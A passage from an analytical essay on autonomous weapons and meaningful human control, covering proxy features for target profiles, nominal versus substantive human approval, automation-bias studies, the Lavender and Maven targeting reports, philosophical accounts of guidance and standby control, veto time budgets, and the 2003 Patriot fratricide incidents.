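Tired and frightened soldiers often fail to notice such things, and a machine with several sensors could detect some of them, so the difference is one of degree and may shrink. The ICRC doubts it will shrink enough when the targets are people, because human movement and behaviour in war vary without limit, while a weapon has to apply a generalised profile. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes contours, features and gestures as "proxy indicators" that such a weapon might use to represent human beings. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose target profiles represent people.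 The draft before the Geneva group did not contain this ban.

### Uniforms and protective emblems

Uniforms are also a proxy, but a conventional one. An army chooses its uniform and orders its soldiers to wear it so that others can tell who they are. An enemy does not have to learn from data that people dressed this way tend to be soldiers. The law also protects the meaning of such signs. Additional Protocol I forbids soldiers to kill by pretending to be civilians or pretending to surrender, and it forbids misuse of the red cross. Someone who misleads others by abusing such a sign commits a wrong.

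People can also use a conventional sign to influence how others treat them. A civilian can avoid military clothing, and a soldier can raise a white flag. But a farmer whose journeys resemble a courier's does not know that he matches a signature, so he can do nothing about it. Keeping signatures secret makes sense if the aim is to stop militants from evading them, but it also prevents innocent people from avoiding a match.

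Even so, conventional signs do not settle who may be attacked. Wounded soldiers are protected though they still wear uniforms, and so are hospitals with no red cross on the roof. A weapon must also be able to detect the sign. *A next generation protective emblem* notes that operators who launch autonomous weapons from far away may be unable to see an emblem at the point of impact, so the weapons would have to detect it and react. The officer's munition could not detect a painted cross, so a hospital could avert an attack only by sending a radio signal that the munition was designed to recognize.

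An air-defence radar has to transmit to find aircraft, so the activity that makes it dangerous also produces its signal. This connection is causal, rather than a convention or a statistical coincidence. The crew can hide the radar by switching it off, but then it can't find aircraft. A rifle has no such connection with membership of an armed group, since a herder's rifle works just as well as a fighter's.

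### Three tests for a proxy

These cases suggest three tests of whether a proxy feature is good enough to select targets. One is stability across settings. Testers should measure the share of matches that are lawful targets in each place where an army might use the weapon, and pay more attention to the worst result than to the average. If nine in ten trials of the rifle detector took place in the district where most armed men are fighters, and one in ten in the other, it would be right in 83% of trials overall despite being wrong in 80% of those in the second district.

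Engineers can build some stability into a classifier. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that support the same best classifier across several training environments. This could discourage a network from relying on sandstone. It would not fix the rifle detector, which recognises rifles equally well everywhere, unless the training data also recorded who the armed men were.

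Testers can also check whether the weapon responds to contrary evidence by keeping the proxy in place and changing the fact it stands for, as in the example of the husky in the snow. They might show the weapon the same rifle in the hands of a man who is surrendering. If it still attacks, another part of the system must catch such cases, or users must keep the weapon away from places where they are likely to occur. The sensitivity required depends on the target. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs little, because missiles do not surrender or carry passengers.

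The remaining test is whether someone can state why the feature indicates a lawful target. An analyst can check, and a lawyer can challenge, the claim that air-defence radars must transmit to find aircraft and that no other radar in the area uses this signal, but a high score from a network gives them no such reason to examine. Stating the link also shows how much of the legal assessment is left to the profile. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law and picking out the particular object. A match with the profile picks out an object, but the object's legal classification then depends on what somebody assumed in advance about everything that matches.

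The officer's munition does well on the last test. It can also do well on stability if she chooses the area carefully and has a recent survey of it. It fails the test of contrary evidence, because after launch it can receive only the radio signals that it uses as its proxy. Armies could try to fix this by having a person approve each match before the weapon attacks, but the approval adds little if that person sees only that the signal matches.

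## Pressing the button: approval without knowledge or judgement

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe an operator who pushes a button whenever a light goes on. They call her control over the weapon "far from meaningful", because she knows nothing about the situation or what her presses do. Article 36 (2016) likewise says that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in a substantive sense.

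Her button presses are an extreme case of nominal approval, which is authorisation by a person who lacks the knowledge, time or judgement to assess what they are authorising. Few armies would create her job on purpose, but they could end up with something close to it through a series of changes that each look reasonable. Suppose engineers add a data link to the officer's munition so that it cannot dive without her approval.

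### How an approval loses its content

The munition still selects which emitter to propose. The officer can reject that emitter, but she doesn't see the ones the munition didn't select, so she cannot redirect it to a more important radar or one further from the town.

The munition also filters the evidence she sees. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate detector in an area with few lawful targets, on average 9.5 alarms were right and 49.5 were wrong. If her screen shows only the words "radar matched", all the alarms look the same to her. Whether she approves every one or tosses a coin each time, about 16% of the strikes she approves will be on lawful targets.

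She can do better only with information from somewhere else. Suppose a camera lets her reject 90% of the false alarms, at the cost of rejecting 5% of the true ones. The share of approved strikes that are on lawful targets is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 9.5}{0.95 \times 9.5 + 0.10 \times 49.5} \approx 0.65.$$

If she has the same camera but trusts the munition so much that she rejects only 10% of the false alarms and none of the true ones, the share is 18%, hardly better than with no camera.

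If the operator needs three minutes to look properly at the camera picture and a new proposal arrives every 20 seconds, she can check one proposal in nine. She could let the other eight lapse, but her commander sent the munition to destroy radars and may ask why so many are still standing.

Finally, approval can become the default. Approving might take one keystroke while refusing requires a written explanation, or the munition might dive unless the operator objects within ten seconds. Defaults contributed to three deaths in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

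Throughout these changes the officer keeps causal control, because each strike still depends on her pressing the key (or, in the last version, on her not objecting). She loses epistemic control once she has neither the evidence nor the time to find out what she is approving. She also loses normative control, because if a radar's crew had surrendered, the same words would have appeared on her screen and she would have pressed the same key.

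She can still stop pressing the button altogether, for instance if she hears that the war is over. That gives her real power, but she can use it to respond only to reasons that apply to all the strikes at once, not to reasons for sparing a particular crew or clinic.

### Deciding from a screen can be enough

Horowitz and Scharre argue that someone who relies on a computer's information to fire can still be in control, unlike the operator with the light bulb. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and processors, may have only seconds to decide, and then leaves a computer to guide the missile. They think she is clearly in control, because she combines what the sensors show with what she knows about the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful and appropriate.

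An operator who presses a button after a signal appears on a display gives substantive approval if the signal is one input to her judgement, but only nominal approval if it replaces her judgement.

They also point out that people share the work. A pilot who bombs a fixed target from a plan may have had no part in choosing it, but lawyers, staff officers and commanders have examined it. Her own approval adds little, but the whole decision can still be careful. This is a fair defence of many ordinary operations, but it fails if everyone in the chain assumes that somebody else did the checking. A machine's recommendation makes that assumption easier, because the analyst and the commander may each expect the other to scrutinise the proposal.

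### What operators do with bad advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine. In the first, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In the second, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. Approving a bad target is an example of the second.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this form in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Nobody told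 them during the mission whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot disagreed at random with people who were right 65% of the time, so it was right in only 35% of its disagreements, and following it usually meant giving up a correct answer. People changed their minds about as often for a machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box (65.1% of disagreements) as for a talking humanoid (67.9%).

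These participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had a fading memory of a brief image and rated their own confidence at about 55 out of 100, while the robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process imagery. Deferring to such a partner is sensible if its advice is any good, and they could not find out that it was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification and that future studies should include trained personnel. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a trained officer would defer, but the study does show that people provide a weak check when their own evidence is poor and nobody tells them whether their answers are right.

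The result also casts some doubt on the popular remedy, suggested by Holbrook and colleagues, of making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation. Their participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer and committed to it before seeing the robot's answer, but most still switched when the robot's answer differed.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

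How often people switched after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. On their theory, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

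The data fit the middle of that account better than the ends. The experts switched even less than the supposedly distrustful novices. Switching is also not in itself a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The data are sparse at the expert end, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### Do soldiers do better?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

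The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging, because an officer who asks how well a system has been tested is doing part of what substantive approval requires.

But the comparison does not show that military training made the difference. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

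Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and interpret this as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it is reliable. That figure is probably misleading because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

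### Feeling responsible

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) at Belgium's Royal Military Academy studied how help from a system affects an operator's sense of having made the decision herself. They gave 31 cadets a radar display showing the positions of allied troops and sometimes an enemy. Sparing the enemy would result in five allied deaths, but attacking might kill allies who were too close. The cadets decided alone, with information processed by a system, or with the system's recommendation.

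They measured the cadets' sense of agency by asking how responsible they felt and by using "intentional binding", the finding that people judge the gap between an action and its effect to be shorter when they acted voluntarily than when they were passive.

A later experiment by the same team, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared an aggressive AI adviser, a conservative one and no AI. In morally difficult cases the advice influenced what cadets chose, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI. However, the binding measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases. This mismatch may arise because binding does not measure agency very well. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, which compared joint actions with human and computer partners, concludes that binding mainly reflects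 how predictable an outcome is.

Time pressure seems to have a similar effect on felt responsibility. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on an attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, average felt responsibility was slightly lower with AI (69) than without it (75), and slightly lower with 4 seconds (71) than with 15 (73). The only reported effect on attack rates was from the type of case. Participants attacked in 96% of clear-cut cases for attacking, 60% of moral dilemmas and 2% of cases where they should have held back.

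So people can feel less responsible without any measurable change in what they do. An operator may also feel fully responsible for strikes she had no means of assessing. That feeling affects how carefully she will examine the next case, but it is poor evidence of how much control she had over those strikes.

Other research that Salatino and colleagues cite does find that haste harms performance. People assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of an automated adviser's mistakes when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. In a simulated luggage check, people with 4.5 seconds per X-ray image performed worse than people with 9, with or without an automated aid, so some of the harm comes from haste rather than automation.

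### When people distrust the machine

Some studies find people much warier of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human ethics adviser. Many in the robot group questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none described following the robot blindly. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people working closely with an AI tool may give its data no weight.

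But what the cadets said about the robot is only partly reassuring, because their choices changed with its advice. When a later recommendation favoured protecting civilians, most of those who had changed their minds earlier did so again, often returning to their original choice. They explained each choice in terms of their own values. People can give sincere reasons for a decision even when different advice would have led them to the opposite one.

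Rejecting a system's correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found, more specifically, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members wrongly told the captain that it was descending as if to attack.

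An operator's distrust of a machine therefore does not show that her approval is substantive. An operator who rejects everything the machine proposes is as insensitive to the facts of each case as one who accepts everything, although mistaken rejections will usually not kill anyone.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of nominal approval in a real war concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The sources said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

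The military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* article from December 2024, judge that the original account was probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had decided to accept.

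Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff used it. They disagree about what it produced and how carefully people checked the results, and outsiders cannot settle this without the military's records.

If the officers' figures were right, the approvals were nominal. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 people comes to about 206 hours of review for the whole list, and roughly 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would catch very few of those mistakes, since a man whose phone use or contacts resembled a militant's would pass the check.

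If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, the operators had more time, and the important decision was how much doubt the commanders would tolerate. That puts the judgement earlier, but it doesn't show that anyone made a judgement about each individual. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate knows that about one person in ten is wrongly identified, but not which people they are.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

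Reports on the American strikes against Iran in 2026 are mostly about speed. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report from March, write that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform named after Project Maven. The system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes the strikes as reportedly based on AI-enabled target selection, and notes that reports of civilian casualties added to concerns about it.

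None of this proves that officers approved targets without judging them. Civilians can die because of outdated intelligence that even a careful officer would have believed. A system that saves hours of copying data between programs may also leave people more time to think.

Software such as Maven may reduce the human work behind each approval. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war an American unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If the two handled similar numbers of targets in similar time, each target received about a hundredth as much human work. Whether the remaining approvals are substantive depends on how much of the lost work was clerical and how much was second looks at the evidence, which the staffing figures don't distinguish.

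### Measuring whether approval is substantive

An inspector with access to an army's records might start with how often operators refuse proposed strikes. If they have approved all 10,000 proposals from a system known to be wrong one time in ten, they are not catching its mistakes. Otherwise, the inspector can learn little from the refusal rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. An operator who refuses 100 at random will stop about 10 bad strikes and 90 good ones, while a careful colleague might also refuse 100 but stop 85 bad strikes and 15 good ones. An operator with an excellent system may rarely have reason to refuse.

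Time per case is similarly one-sided evidence. If the file on a target takes two minutes to read and the operator approved it after 20 seconds, she didn't read all of it. But an hour's delay doesn't show that she studied the file, since she may have been away from her desk, and 20 seconds may be enough for someone who has watched the site all week. Whether she takes longer over difficult cases than easy ones is more informative, though someone has to grade the difficulty first.

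Planted errors test an operator's judgement more directly. Airport security services already project images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An army could mix false proposals into an operator's queue, with a safeguard so that approving one cannot launch anything, and count how many she catches. It would also need to count the good proposals she refuses, because otherwise she could pass by refusing everything.

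Such a test needs many cases. If the operator catches all of 20 planted errors, the inspector can be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about 14% of errors of that kind. If she catches all of 60, the bound falls to about 5%. The result applies only to the kinds of error that were planted, which is a serious restriction because testers can plant only mistakes they have thought of. An operator who reliably spots a hospital on the map may still approve a strike on a civilian truck that everyone has mistaken for a launcher.

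Planting errors may also improve the performance it is meant to measure. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. An operator who handles 50 proposals a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 will meet a real mistake about once every 20 working days, and may have stopped looking by then. Regular planted errors give her a reason to keep looking, but her score then applies only if the army keeps planting them.

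In an exercise, the inspector could instead use Holbrook and colleagues' method of giving matched groups of operators the same evidence with opposite advice. If 90% approve a strike when the system recommends it and 20% when it advises against it, the advice largely determines their decisions. That may be acceptable when the evidence is ambiguous and the system is good, but it is alarming when the file contains a clear photograph of an ambulance.

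None of these tests shows whether operators are free to refuse in practice. To find out, the inspector would have to check how often superiors overruled refusals, how much paperwork refusals caused, and whether operators who refused were promoted as often as their colleagues. If nobody has ever refused, she would have to interview the operators in private, away from the officers who evaluate them.

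## Actual guidance and the ability to intervene

An operator may be able to stop a strike but never have reason to. Suppose the officer's munition has a data link, and this time it dives on its own unless she presses an abort key. She watches the whole flight, sees nothing wrong and doesn't press the key. The munition does exactly what it would have done without her, so it isn't obvious that her power to stop it gave her any control over the strike.

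### Responsible without an alternative

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Most philosophers had taken the opposite for granted. He begins with a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and obeys, the threat excuses him. But if he acts on his original decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to make him do the same thing.

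Jones could arguably still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt adds a second man, Black, who wants Jones to perform some action and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but this played no part in what he did, so it seems unreasonable to excuse him because of it. Frankfurt concludes that being unable to do otherwise does not excuse a person unless he acted *only* because of it.

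In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) uses a driving lesson to distinguish two kinds of control. A learner turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had shown any sign of turning another way, the instructor would have used his own controls to turn the car right, but he never has to. The learner has guidance control because the process that actually turns the car, her own steering, responds to reasons. She lacks regulative control, the ability to bring about a different outcome, because the car would have gone right whatever she tried.

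Some philosophers think that Jones and the learner did have an alternative, if only a small one. Keith Wyma recalls his first bicycle ride without training wheels, when his father ran alongside with his arms around him, ready to catch him but not holding him. Wyma thinks the ride was his own achievement because he could have wobbled enough to need catching, and didn't. Similarly, Jones could at least have made Black step in. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, replies that Jones would then have escaped responsibility by accident. It is hard to see how adding a possible outcome in which Jones does not act freely could make him responsible for what he actually does.

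The dispute continues. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* agrees with Frankfurt that free will is compatible with determinism, but argues that his stories persuade people only through a bad argument. Still, a point similar to Fischer's reply is useful for weapons. If nothing would ever prompt an operator to press the abort key, so that she could press it only by accident, the key adds very little to her control.

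### The munition in the learner's seat

With an abort key, the officer is like the instructor and the munition is like the learner. The comparison is imperfect because the learner, unlike the munition, is a person who can be held responsible for the turn. Frankfurt's argument preserves the responsibility of whoever actually guided the act. Anyone who uses it to defend weapons without an override must therefore identify a human who guided the strike *through* the munition, such as the officer, by choosing the area and launching it.

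The officer also differs from Jones in what she knows. Jones is unaware of Black, so his lack of alternatives cannot affect his decision. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) retells John Locke's example of a man in the same position, who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. But an officer whose munition has no link knows before launch that she will not be able to recall it. If the radar's crew might surrender in the third hour, that is a reason not to launch, or to set a shorter flight. Her inability to stop the munition does not excuse her, and may make her original decision worse.

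### Control on standby

The philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued that people can control things without doing anything to them. He calls this virtual control, and illustrates it with a cowboy who lets his cattle wander while they keep roughly to the trail, but is ready to ride in if they stray. Pettit (2024) applies a similar idea to democracy, where citizens may control the government's conduct "on an active or standby basis". By this standard, Black has a great deal of control over what Jones does, although he never intervenes.

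Two supervisors with identical abort keys can differ greatly in virtual, or standby, control. One follows the munition's flight, knows which targets she would not want it to attack, and would press the key if the munition turned towards one. The other is asleep beside the key. Neither presses it, and both munitions destroy a radar. The first supervisor had standby control, because the strike would not have happened if she had seen good reason to stop it. The second had a key but no standby control, because a sleeping supervisor cannot notice a reason to use it.

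This also suggests how to tell control from a safeguard. A fuse that cuts the power when a circuit overheats is a safeguard, because it responds to heat and not to anyone's judgement. A timer that destroys the munition after three hours is similar, though someone used judgement in setting it. An abort key gives the supervisor control to the extent that her judgement, and not just the state of the machine, determines whether the flight continues.

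The means of intervening must also work. Fischer describes a man, John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. Suppose instead that the water is safe, but an irresistible urge would have stopped John if he had begun to consider a rescue. John still could not have saved the child, but he does seem responsible for failing to, because nothing in the water would have stopped a rescue attempt.

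To explain the difference, Fischer holds fixed the conditions that were actually present, leaves out any intervention that never happened, and asks whether a different movement of the person's body would have changed the result. The same test works for a veto. If a supervisor watches a munition head for a clinic and decides not to stop it, but her link is dead, pressing the key would have changed nothing. Like John with the sharks, she may deserve blame for not trying, but she had no control over whether the munition hit the clinic. The same is true if the link works but is too slow.

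### Must a person decide close to the attack?

Peter Asaro demands a human decision shortly before each attack. In a 2012 article, he argued that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement, and that the rights to life and to due process forbid people to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a person has determined that it is legitimate in that particular case. One strong argument for this timing is that some reasons against an attack, such as a surrender, don't exist until shortly before it, so nobody can take them into account earlier.

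But a late decision can be worse informed than an early one. A planner who studied an area for a week may know more about it than an operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture. Requiring the operator's approval would then satisfy the rule about timing without supplying the judgement Asaro wants. He could fairly reply that armies should not use weapons against people where there is no time for judgement, but this is less convincing for defences that shoot down missiles, because missiles have nobody on board.

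Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control of an outcome without being near it in space or time. They describe an airliner with a system that steers it away from an imminent collision. Pilots can override the system, but by default they defer to it in a split-second emergency. A pilot's main duty is therefore to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, or to rely on others who have checked. If he neglects this duty and is later "locked-in", his responsibility traces back to the neglect.

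Overriding such a system can also be disastrous, so a live override is not always an improvement. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead of their collision avoidance system's instruction to climb.

The comparison's weakness is that a pilot knows in advance that the system has to avoid other aircraft, while wars produce reasons that nobody listed beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still give the override a role, citing the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who thinks a general should ask before deployment whether her staff could deactivate an autonomous drone immediately if conditions required it. On their account, an override is one way to make a weapon respond to human reasons, and it becomes more important when the weapon cannot detect those reasons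 itself.

In *The Control Paradox* (2020), Ezio Di Nucci observes that people often introduce technology to gain control over a task and then fear they have lost control to it. He thinks a better understanding of delegation would resolve this paradox, since delegating a task can be a way of controlling it. A general who insisted on aiming every rifle would control much less of a battle than one who gave orders and left soldiers to carry them out.

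But delegation increases control only if the delegate does what the delegator wants, and she needs some way to find out and respond if it doesn't. An officer whose munition has no link can respond by refusing to use that model again. This gives her some regulative control over how her unit fights in the long run, but none over the munition already in the air, so her refusal doesn't help the crew that has just surrendered.

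### A time budget

Everyone in this debate can agree that an override is useless if it comes too late. A supervisor can stop a weapon only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} < t_{\text{commit}},$$

where $t_{\text{commit}}$ runs from the moment she could first detect a reason to stop until the last moment at which the weapon can still be stopped.

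For a munition of a given speed, the time an officer has to intervene depends greatly on when she learns of a reason to do so. If a radar's crew surrenders 40 minutes before the munition dives and a nearby patrol reports it at once, she has almost 40 minutes. If she learns of the surrender only from the munition's camera during the dive, she may have ten seconds.

Missile defence usually allows much less time. Assume that a radar picks up an object 40 kilometres away, approaching at one kilometre per second. The software takes 3 seconds to classify it as a missile, and the battery must launch an interceptor at least 12 seconds before it arrives. That leaves the operator $40 - 3 - 12 = 25$ seconds. The times below are also assumptions:

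| Step | Checking only the screen | Also calling headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 s | 3 s |
| Understand the situation | 15 s | 45 s |
| Decide | 5 s | 5 s |
| Transmit the order | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 24 s | 54 s |

The operator has just enough time to check her screen, but she cannot find out anything that is not on it. If the screen is wrong, her veto will rarely help. If she runs out of time, the outcome depends on the battery's default. A battery that fires unless she objects may destroy a friendly aircraft, while one that waits for her approval may let a missile through.

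A person supervising many weapons can be unable to attend to them all, even when each weapon allows enough time on its own. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each drone begins an attack every ten minutes on average, and each attack becomes irrevocable 30 seconds after she receives an alert. The four steps together take her 20 seconds. Two attacks a minute therefore take up 40 seconds of every 60, so she has enough time on average.

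However, the alerts will sometimes come close together, and she must start on each one within 10 seconds. Let $r$ be the number of attacks per second, $s$ the seconds she needs for each, and $w$ the seconds she can wait before starting. If attacks begin at random and independently, and she skips any that she is too late to stop, the share she can review in time (when $w$ is no longer than $s$) is

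$$\frac{e^{rw}}{1 + rs\,e^{rw}}.$$

For 20 drones, $r = 1/30$ and she has a chance to veto about 72% of the attacks. The rest go ahead without one, although she is idle for about half the time. The share she can veto falls to 54% with 40 drones, and is only 92% even with five. Real attacks may cluster more than this, because drones that reach a defended area together will find targets together.

Engineers could make the drones wait for her to review each attack, but targets move during the delay, and late corrections can make a system unstable.

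### The Patriot shootdowns

The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot air-defence batteries for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the batteries' missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas under their protection, and none did any damage. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

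The Board reported that the batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the operators were trained to trust the software. This approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In this war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software had misidentified only one flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time.

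On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the system had identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon with the same purpose as the officer's munition. The software's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed.

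The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute is enough time for the steps in either column of the table above, including the call to headquarters. But FlightGlobal (2004) reports that a problem with the battery's communications suite left it in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the machine was acting alone.

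The crew therefore had a veto and time to use it, but no good reason to. Their system showed an incoming missile, and if it had been right, waiting would have put their lives at risk. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training, the routing of the aircraft and the battery's isolation.

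Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier in an F/A-18. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which summarises the official findings, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, so a command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to "launch status". Paul Scharre later wrote that this order was meant only to make the launchers ready, but that the battery was in automatic mode and fired by itself. If so, the people in command thought they could still decide whether to fire after giving an order that caused the battery to fire.

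The second battery's report may also have looked like independent confirmation, although both batteries could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

In another incident that spring, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. He chose the target and fired the missile himself, so direct human control did not prevent the mistake.

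Outside intervention could still help. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who was with a Patriot crew when a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The technician apparently had information that the people at the screens lacked.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the battery's major actions. It also recommended repairing the identification system and improving information sharing between air-defence units. The Tornado case suggests that more operator oversight and control would achieve little without the other two measures, because a crew with full authority to hold fire would probably still have fired if its screen had shown the same information.

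### When a veto is worth having

The ability to intervene adds moral value when a reason to stop could arise after launch, the supervisor could learn of it in time, and she would act on it. An officer who receives reports from patrols near the radar can spare a crew that surrenders, but her munition cannot do so on its own. Her veto also makes surrender worthwhile for the crew, because someone can now accept it.

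A veto is useless if the supervisor sees only what the weapon has already taken into account and cannot interpret it any better, if she has no time to use the veto, or if the army would punish her for using it. Such a veto may be worse than none when commanders rely on it to justify using a weapon where they would otherwise have thought it too dangerous to use.

Even a working veto can do harm, because supervisors sometimes stop attacks that should go ahead. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 attacks are mistakes, and a supervisor stops 6 of those 10 but also stops 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Her veto does more good than harm only if a mistaken attack is more than about eight times as bad as a wrongly cancelled one.

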